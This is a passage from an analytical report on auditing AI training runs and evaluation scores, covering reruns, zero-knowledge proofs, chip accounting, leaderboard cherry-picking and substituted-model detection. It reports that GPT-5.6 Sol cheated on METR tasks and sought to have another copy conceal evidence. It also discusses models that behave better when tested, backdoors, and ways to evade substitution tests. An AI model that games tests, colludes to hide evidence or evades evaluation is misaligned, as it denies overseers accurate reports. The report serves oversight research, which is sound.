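The method is therefore good at detecting very large training runs but useless for small ones. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that monitoring runs of about 10^25 operations worldwide would take around 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

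Shavit does not claim to have built this design. It needs chips with security features that many older chips lack. It also depends on a reliable way to tell a genuine training record from a forged one, which Shavit left as an open problem.

### Reruns that differ in the last digit

A rerun of training has to allow for small differences because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives the same result, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Srivastava and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that even someone who follows a training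 recipe exactly will end up with slightly different weights.

Any tolerance large enough to allow for rounding errors also leaves room for small deliberate changes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect very small changes to the weights, which might be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

The company Gensyn has shown that a developer can remove the differences between training runs on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s. The training software adds numbers in a fixed order on every kind of chip, rounds in the same way everywhere, and calculates each random number from its position in a sequence. The order of the data doesn't depend on how many chips are in use. An auditor can rerun a training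 step on a single consumer graphics card or an Apple computer and should get the same bits as the original cluster.

Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about five times relative to optimised standard software, but that figure excludes the time spent computing fingerprints. The actual run computed one at every step, which added about six seconds each time. With fingerprinting included, training ran at 169,400 tokens a second in their speed tests, against 1.14 million for the standard software, a slowdown of about 6.7 times. They expect to eliminate most of the fingerprinting time by computing the fingerprints on the chips.

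At the speed measured on eight H100s, a single H100 would need roughly 15 minutes to rerun a typical training step and about 2.4 years to rerun all 80,957. The paper therefore proposes that many volunteers certify a few steps each. The fingerprint at the end of one step has to match the one at the start of the next, so certificates for every step would together cover the whole run. The paper describes the tools for this but gives no count of the steps that outsiders have certified.

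The audit is also not fully independent, because it depends on the developer's software, Gensyn's own proprietary arithmetic library. An auditor who suspected Gensyn would want a second version from someone else.

Exact repetition also lets a referee settle disputes about a machine-learning job with little computation. Arun and colleagues, several of whom later worked on OPEN-1B, proposed a system for this, *Verde*, in 2025. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that refereed reruns need only one honest provider among several. If two parties have both run the 80,957 steps and kept a fingerprint of each step, they can find the first disagreement in about 17 comparisons by repeatedly halving the range. The referee then has to rerun only that step. This is a good way to check rented computing, but in an audit somebody would first have to pay for a second full run.

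### Proofs that keep the data secret

Reruns require the developer to show its data and weights to someone, or at least to load them onto computers that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a short file that lets a verifier check, without seeing the private numbers involved, that the developer did a stated calculation correctly.

It may seem strange that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it, but there is a simple example. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. The verifier picks a random list of numbers *r*, multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. If

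*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8] and *C* = [19 22; 43 50],

then with *r* = (1, 1) both routes give (41, 93). Had the developer written 23 instead of 22, the second route would have given (42, 93). For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this check needs about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than working out *C* again.

The check fails on the rounded arithmetic that AI chips use, because the two routes can round differently even when *C* is correct. Existing zero-knowledge systems therefore convert the model's numbers into a form that allows exact arithmetic. They prove that a close approximation of the training calculation was correct.

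They are also slow. Xia and colleagues report that one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though the step adjusts only a small add-on and not the model's original weights. At the slower end, 10,000 steps that took 40 minutes to run would take 29 days to prove on one chip. Checking a proof is much faster, usually taking seconds or less.

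In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that developers could avoid these costs by proving only random samples of a training run. Before training, the developer would publish fingerprints of its data, starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, the chips would fingerprint six intermediate results in each layer at every step, while a network tap fingerprinted traffic between machines. An auditor would then pick a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer would rerun that step and prove that the chosen numbers matched the fingerprints and followed from the declared procedure. The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually performed.

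Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most of that, 1.6–8.2%, comes from making the chips repeat their work exactly. They measured this part on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s, and it rose with the length of the text the model was processing. The remaining 0.5–1.5%, for fingerprinting, is an estimate for software they have yet to optimise.

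Their slowdown is far smaller than OPEN-1B's partly because their design needs the same result only from the same kind of hardware, while OPEN-1B gives the same result on different kinds. They also measured the slowdown for only one way of dividing a model among chips. Large runs often combine several, and for one common method, the existing ways of getting exact repetition reduce the speed at which chips exchange data by 64–89%.

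Proving one full training step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours and add about $14,000 to the cost. For a run of 100,000 steps with a $100 million budget, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving ten full steps and thousands of smaller pieces, which would cost about $326,000. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget.

Even the proof of a full step relies on sampling. The auditor would typically check 4,605 numbers from each large result. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about one in 10^20, but that chance would rise to 99.5% if only one in a million were wrong.

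That may be enough to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, since cheating on size requires large deviations. A developer that secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared would use undeclared data in about half of its steps. Seven random checks would expose it with 99% probability.

The paper's title overstates what it achieves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and think a working trial is about three years away. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of how to adjust each weight) in the arithmetic that chips use, for a model with even a million parameters. They call this their riskiest milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the system. Hardware faults might also silently corrupt several hundred calculations in a run of this size, and each one could look like tampering. The design doesn't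 cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest now do.

### How far the tests have got

| Method | What it assumes | What it supports | Extra cost | Largest test by the researchers named above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns with a tolerance, plus memorisation tests | The developer shares its data and checkpoints, and has no new way to forge them | The record approximately yields the model | About 1.3%, plus reruns | A full run of a 124-million-parameter model; the memorisation effect alone at 1 billion |
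| Exact reruns | Every calculation follows a fixed order | Each step that someone reruns is exactly right | Training is 5 to 7 times slower, and auditors must pay for the reruns | A full run of a 1.61-billion-parameter model |
| Chip snapshots | Secure chips, a complete list of them, and a sound test for training records | No large forbidden run took place on the listed chips | Brief pauses, storage and inspections | None |
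| Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning | Sound cryptography and a converted version of the model's arithmetic | The declared step led from one set of weights to the next | About 1,000 times the cost of the step | Single steps on a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled training steps | Repeatable hardware and a trustworthy network tap | The record is free of widespread errors | A claimed 2–10%, plus about 0.3% for proofs | None; the cost of exact repetition at 7 billion parameters |

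The models in these tests took far less computation to train than the largest models do. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so OPEN-1B needed about 4 × 10^21 operations. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, needed about 3.8 × 10^25, roughly 10,000 times as many. A developer could still start using exact reruns on its smaller models now, which would show whether the software works on a commercial training system.

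### Data that the record leaves out

A developer could add undeclared training before, during or after the run it reports. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, gives the example of a company that trains a model on privately collected data, then on approved data, and reports only the training on approved data. The best defence is to require starting weights from a public random-number generator, because already trained weights wouldn't match its output.

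Data secretly added during the run is harder to detect. A memorisation test can't reveal it, because the verifier would need the secret examples to measure the model's loss on them. Choi and colleagues tried adding 50% more text to one segment of a GPT-2 run, and in another trial 5% more data in the form of computer code. The memorisation test detected neither addition. But the weights had moved unusually far during the altered segment, and a rerun confirmed that something was wrong. Both the memorisation test and the check on weight movement would have missed a modest addition to a few segments.

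Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that adding a few training examples is enough to plant a backdoor. An exact rerun would expose such an addition only if the auditor reran the step where it was made. If one of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps were altered, rerunning 1,000 at random would have about a 1.2% chance of including it. Ruling out even one altered step requires rerunning all of them, which costs about as much as the original training. That is a lot to ask for a $100 million model, though it might be reasonable for one that a government intends to use in weapons or power stations.

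An exact match also does not show that the declared data is harmless. If the developer lists a poisoned file among millions of others and trains on it, every rerun will still match, although the auditor at least has the file and can look for it.

Training after the last reported checkpoint is easier to detect in principle, because it changes the weights. An auditor can compare that checkpoint's fingerprint with the fingerprint of the model in use, provided the developer gives access to the right model.

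Reinforcement learning complicates these checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could commit in advance to the random seeds behind a model's attempts at each task, so that a verifier could regenerate them. They would start with tasks such as mathematics, which a simple program can score. Regenerating attempts would be much harder for agents like OpenAI's, which left each other messages during training. To repeat what one agent did, the verifier would need an exact record of every message and web page that agent received, and the developer would supply that record.

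### Runs that have no record

To rule out an undeclared run, the auditor has to start with the hardware and ask what each chip was doing.

Scher and Thiergart describe a version of the monthly balance of computing that counts chip-hours. A verifier confirms the data centre's register of what its chips did, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified records account for 68 million of these, 4 million remain unaccounted for.

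A run of 10^25 operations would need about 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% of the chips' maximum speed but only 2.8 million at full speed, so the auditor has to assume the highest speed the developer could plausibly reach. The auditor also has to add up the leftover chip-hours across months, because two months would leave 8 million, enough for the run even at 40%.

Shavit's snapshots offer a more direct check, because a randomly chosen chip may hold weights that match no declared run. But both methods fail if some chips are missing from the list. By Shavit's figures, about 4,030 H100s working at full speed for a year could carry out a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If those chips were on a list of 100,000, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run, but an auditor who inspected every listed chip would still miss it if the chips used were in an unlisted building.

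An auditor can't safely ignore small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could work together on one large run. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because the same hardware runs climate models and other scientific work. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer had let inspectors monitor.

The list of chips therefore can't come only from the developer. Shavit thought it feasible to track new chips from the factory, because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make advanced chips in 2023. But chip makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of them by then. A national regulator auditing one company could start by checking chip makers' sales records and cloud companies' rental records for chips missing from the company's list.

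## Whether an evaluation record is evidence about the deployed model

An auditor who could prove how a company trained a model would still have to test the model to learn what it can do. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 64% of a set of hacking tasks, and a regulator wants to know how dangerous the company's product is. Applying the score to the product relies on five assumptions, each of which can be false even when every entry in the evaluation record is true.

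| Link | What the auditor needs to know | How it can fail without a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model took the test | The company tested one version and released another |
| Settings | What instructions, tools, safeguards and number of attempts the model had | Customers can give the model tools that it lacked in the test |
| Runs kept | How many times the company ran the test | The company ran it ten times and reported one result |
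| Transcripts | Whether they match what the model did | The harness dropped a reply without recording it |
| Scoring | Whether the scorer counted the right things | The scorer counted a stolen answer as a solution |

### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a rating for each model. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, in an announcement that Willison reproduced.

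People who downloaded Maverick got the standard version, not the experimental one tested on LMArena. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, and The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

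Meta had not entered anything false. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta did not mention that the result didn't apply to the version people could download. An auditor who checked the votes and the arithmetic would have confirmed the score, but could still have been wrong about the released model.

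Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company, so he was not a neutral witness, but the practice he described would mislead people even if each score were accurate. If one version scores 90 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 70 and 85, a company could publish the 90 and the 85 even though neither version achieved both.

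In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues warned in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that LMArena did not guarantee that a model listed on its leaderboard was the one customers got. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that September, limits the leaderboard to generally available models, but someone still has to check that the listed and deployed models are the same.

Matching the weights isn't enough when the product is an agent. Zhao argues that the records must also identify the version of each tool description and each control, such as a required human approval step, and that these versions must match those in use. A draft documentation standard from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A company could therefore follow the draft exactly without documenting the controls that determine what its agent is allowed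 to do.

### Settings that change the score

The same model can behave very differently under different settings. OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in that a commercial product's software and instructions could make its models far less likely to attack infrastructure. METR believes that the prompts in a test harness and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

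The score also depends on how many attempts the test allows. If a model breaks into a system on 20% of its attempts, it will score 20% on a test that allows one attempt, and 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, on a test that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success. Both scores are correct, but the second is more relevant if attackers can try repeatedly.

An auditor also has to know whether the company left the model's safeguards on during the test. A test without them is better for estimating what the model could do if someone stole it or got around the safeguards, while a test with them is better for predicting what ordinary customers will see. Companies and journalists can easily mislead people by quoting a score from one kind of test to support a claim that calls for the other.

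### The best of ten runs

A model rarely gets exactly the same score twice because its output is partly random. Suppose its true average on a test is 60, and repeated scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being below 63. In ten runs, the chance that every score is below 63 is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so half the time the best of ten is at least 3 points too high. On average, the best of ten is 63.1, and the best of a hundred is 65.

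A company that wanted its model to look harmless would report the lowest score instead. If stricter rules apply to models that score 50 or more on a hacking test, and a model's true average is 51, a single run has about a 31% chance of scoring below 50. With ten runs, the chance that at least one scores below 50 is about 97.5%.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model on Chatbot Arena twice under different names. The identical entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could explain the 17-point difference. But a company that can enter many versions and publish only one can use these chance differences to improve its rank. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

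Singh and colleagues also identified 27 unreleased variants that Meta was testing on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. If all 27 had been equally good, and the margins of error above are 95% intervals, luck alone would have put the highest score about 21 points above their true level. The actual benefit is unknown because they couldn't see the private variants' scores. Their simulations don't settle it either, because one passage of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

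LMArena rejected the study's conclusions and, according to The Decoder, called testing before release a legitimate way to find the version people like best. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said that every provider may test several variants and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as users cast fresh votes. The second point is a good one, because if luck in the first 2,000 votes adds 20 points to a model's score, another 18,000 votes reduce the lucky votes to a tenth of the total and the error to about 2 points. However, fresh votes can't correct a score that a newspaper has already printed. A company's safety report has no equivalent of fresh votes, and the chosen score usually stays as published.

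Singh and colleagues could count the private variants because the tests took place on a public website. They collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. Outsiders can't do this when a company tests a model on its own computers. In that case, an auditor should ask the company how many runs took place and check the answer against the job-scheduler log or, better, against a count of model calls recorded by a system the company doesn't control.

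### Transcripts with missing replies

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from coding agents with a separate ledger and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all came from SWE-agent, which discards some of the model's replies. Suppose a safety test counts how often a model tries to delete a protected file. An auditor who recounts from the transcripts will undercount if the model makes an attempt in a reply that the harness rejects and doesn't save.

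Transcripts can also contain false entries, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, and an AI grader may not notice them unless someone tells it to look. Dai and colleagues made aider add an invented sentence to 14 transcripts, then gave them to an AI reader. The reader flagged all 14 when asked whether each record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. A grader's instructions usually resemble the second question, so it would be worth having a separate reader check each transcript for false entries before anyone scores it.

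### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to a day.

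The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

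| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simpler example shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks. It completes three and fails two without cheating, and it cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those runs are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first method but within it under the other two.

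Evaluators can count runs in which the model cheated as failures, discard them, or count them as successes, and each method measures something different. Counting them as failures gives a cautious estimate of what the model does when it follows the rules. That estimate may be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it didn't solve as intended, although the ability to find and exploit a hidden answer may itself be dangerous. Under all three methods, any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success.

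METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. The outside evaluator therefore relied partly on the company's own scores when its own measurement failed. METR disclosed this, so readers can discount the conclusion if they don't trust those scores.

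AI graders can also introduce errors. Dai and colleagues used three AI models to mark answers about what had gone wrong in each coding run. Human annotators who re-marked a sample were stricter, but the ranking of the AI readers stayed the same. Errors like this have little effect on which of two models scores higher, but they can change whether a model scores above the fixed threshold at which a rule applies.

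A scorer may also work perfectly on a test that measures the wrong thing. CatchBench, a benchmark from Zhao's team, tests programs that look for AI agents with more permissions than they need. On one of its six data sources, a rule based only on the order in which the permissions appeared got a perfect score, because the people who built that data had unintentionally let the order reveal the answers. Zhao therefore recommends comparing every evaluation score with a trivial method's score, separately for each data source.

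### Committing to the test plan

The easiest remedy is for the company to write down, before it starts, which model it will test, under which settings, how many times, and how it will treat cheating and failed runs. It can give the auditor a fingerprint of the plan and of the model's weights on a known date. For any claim about an agent, Zhao similarly recommends that the auditor and the company agree on the decision rule before anyone looks at the records.

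Dai and colleagues' own study shows how registering experiments in advance can prevent researchers from making excuses later. They registered each experiment and reported that 45 of their 59 predictions for the later experiments held. For their survey of agent frameworks, they had decided beforehand that human annotators must agree with the AI judge at least 80% of the time. The annotators agreed in 26 of 33 cases, or 79%, so the researchers based no claims on most of what they had surveyed. If they had chosen the threshold afterwards, they could easily have called 79% good enough.

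A test plan doesn't stop a company from trying several versions or settings first, then committing to the one that gave the best result. The company could also run the planned test twice and report only one run. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. This works on a platform that receives every entry, but an auditor would need another way to count runs in a company's own laboratory.

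### Rerunning the test

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by running the tests themselves. They then know how many runs took place, keep their own transcripts and choose the scoring rules. They should run the test several times. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, a single rerun 3 points below the company's figure is weak evidence of exaggeration. The average of ten reruns has a standard error of 0.63 points, so an exaggeration of 3 points would be fairly clear.

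The tasks should be new, because companies can train on old ones. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Much of the higher score therefore reflected familiarity with one kind of question. Secret tasks may not be suitable for a second audit, because the company can keep a copy once an auditor sends them to a model on its servers.

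An auditor can't tell which model is answering just by running the test. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's interface, as most outside evaluators do, and had to trust that OpenAI had connected it to the right model.

### Detecting a substituted model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) studies whether a customer can detect that a provider has secretly replaced the advertised model. It mainly considers providers that, to save money, use a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the same weights less precisely. An auditor has the same problem if a company connects evaluators to one model and customers to another.

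Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. Models often knew their family name, but gave correct details such as their size less than 5% of the time. Telling a model that it was Llama also made it much less likely to identify itself correctly. (This is a weakness in Singh and colleagues' count of private variants, which relied partly on what the models said about themselves.)

A better method is to train a classifier to recognise each model's style of writing. Another is an equality test, which compares the answers from the interface with answers from a trusted copy of the model:

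1. The auditor sends the same questions to both and collects two piles of answers.
2. The auditor counts how many positions in a pair of answers contain the same token, averaged over many pairs.
3. The auditor adds the averages for pairs within each pile and subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs. If answers from the same pile match in 10 positions on average and mixed pairs match in 9, the result is 10 + 10 − 18 = 2.
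4. The auditor shuffles the answers between the piles 1,000 times and repeats the calculation. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the models are probably different.

The first two results below come from an earlier study that Cai and colleagues cite, and the others from their own experiments.

| Test | What the provider substituted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | A different model | About 98% accuracy |
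| Style classifier | A larger or smaller model from the same series | About 80% accuracy |
| Style classifier | A quantised copy | 49–52% accuracy, no better than guessing |
| Equality test | A quantised copy of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Under 20% detected, usually about 5% |
| Equality test | A quantised copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, for a fifth of the answers | About 5% detected, the same as the false alarm rate |

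Mixing in a few substituted answers evades the equality test so well because the test measures a squared difference. Replacing a fifth of the answers produces only 0.2^2, or 4%, of the signal that replacing all of them would. Asking more questions would help, but detecting a small substitution could require far more than most auditors can practically ask.

These tests are therefore good at catching a crude swap, such as Meta's standard model for its chattier one, but poor at catching a careful one. A quantised copy usually behaves much like the original, so failing to detect it may not matter much for safety. A model with a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger would be much more worrying, because it could write ordinary answers exactly as the approved model does, and neither test would detect the swap.

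The tests can also raise false alarms, because Cai and colleagues found that the same model could give noticeably different answers when run on different companies' software. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors should therefore write new questions that look like ordinary use, and send some of them from an account the company doesn't associate with the audit.

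Substitution is easier to detect when an auditor can see the probability a model assigns to each token. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface could show the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic's showed none. An auditor could make access to these probabilities a condition of the audit. Goyal and colleagues found with their small models that access to the layers nearest the input helps even more when a developer may be substituting answers.

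### Signed scores from protected hardware

In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues proposed running safety tests inside protected hardware that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The chip's signed attestation would confirm which test was run on which model.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. The protected program would produce a signed, timestamped file containing the score and fingerprints of the application, the model and the marking instructions. An applicant could have an auditor confirm that the agency used the approved model and didn't change the score later, while the model and instructions stayed secret. The same kind of file could link a hacking score to a particular set of weights, prompts and tasks.

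This would be strong evidence about the model and settings during the test. To link the test to the deployed model, the auditor would also need an attested fingerprint from the servers that customers use. Bicakci notes that Microsoft already offers attested AI services and that Anthropic has published a design for one, so this is becoming practical.

Attestation doesn't show how many tests the company ran. A company could run the protected test ten times, get ten genuine signed scores and hand over only the highest. To prevent this, the protected program could encrypt every score so that only the auditor could read it. The company could still withhold some scores, but it would have to choose them without knowing which were high, so the scores it handed over should be right on average.

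Attestation also doesn't confirm that the test is good. If the scoring program counts cheating as success, the hardware will sign the inflated score. Bicakci similarly warns that attestation can't show that a decision was fair or scientifically correct.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof could provide similar evidence without requiring anyone to trust the chip's manufacturer. In 2024, South and colleagues proposed publishing a score with a proof that a model with particular secret weights achieved it on a stated set of questions.

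The method is far too slow for the largest models. Bicakci thinks such proofs take too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters and expects them to become useful only in the medium or long term. The proofs are also better suited to question-and-answer tests than to tests of agents. An agent's score depends on how websites, programs and other computers responded to it, and a proof of the model's calculations doesn't show that those responses were genuine.

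The company could also produce ten proofs and publish only one. For now, attested hardware combined with a fixed test plan and some reruns by the auditor is the more realistic choice.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Even when every link in the evidence behind a score is correct, the score may predict behaviour in use poorly because the conditions differ. On CatchBench, one set of rules scored 0.96 out of 1 on one data source and 0.41 on another, and the average of 0.65 would have been a poor guide to either. Zhao concludes that even a well-documented evaluation can't establish how a tool will perform in a new deployment.

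A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves in 1% of all other runs, and recognises 95% of tests. Its misconduct rate in tests will be 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 61% chance of seeing no misconduct. The usual calculation would then put the rate below 0.3%, although the rate in ordinary use is 1%.

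METR saw signs that this could become a problem when GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. An auditor can't measure the problem just by counting how often a model mentions being tested, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

METR nevertheless found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected incidents of misconduct and shared them with METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. This inference is reasonable for a model that hides little but much weaker for one that has learned to hide its behaviour, and the reported incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR said it might become more worried if future models appeared to behave much better, because training could have taught them to avoid detection.

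METR believes ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. With that access, evaluators could compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real work on similar tasks. They could also replay real tasks with a small change, such as an easy opportunity to steal a password. These replays should be harder for the model to recognise as tests than artificial exercises. If the model behaved very differently in the replays than in the official evaluation, that would be good evidence that the official score is misleading.

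## Who chooses the auditor and what the law can compel

Companies currently choose who evaluates their AI models. Reuters reports that experts worry about the evaluators' independence. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". Better records don't help much if the auditor has a reason to overlook what is in them, or if the company can refuse to hand them over. Regulators in other fields have tried to fix both problems by changing who hires the auditor and by penalizing companies for missing records.

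### Auditors whom the factories hired

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in its waste water and chimneys. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

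*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the third-party audit system worked badly. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably reporting some readings they had not taken.

The researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat a sample of the measurements to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings did. Across all the air and water pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. So about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

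The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who reported very clean air might have attracted attention.

### Changing who hires and pays

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement on all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the factories and changed four things:

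1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

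False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not disappear. For airborne particles, 39% of the new auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

About 30% of the factories filed no report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers adjusted for the kinds of factory that failed to report, the drop was still large, at 19 points instead of 23.

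Audit firms that worked under both arrangements were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new one. The same firms told the truth more often when they had less to lose by it, so the experiment didn't succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories with the new arrangement than in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

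But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

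The four changes were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The experiment was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. A factory could still secretly reward a lenient auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison.

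The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years if, for example, the auditors and the people checking them began to collude.

### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

The repeat measurements seem the easiest part to copy. A regulator could have a second team rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, or search the same transcripts for misconduct. If each test were selected for rerunning independently and an evaluator misreported ten results, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was rerun (1 − 0.8^10).

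Paying evaluators from a central fund would also be simple. Developers could contribute in proportion to the computing power they use, and would then have no fee to withhold from an evaluator. METR already refuses payment from developers, but most evaluation firms can't operate on donations alone. Anthropic pays Faculty, for example.

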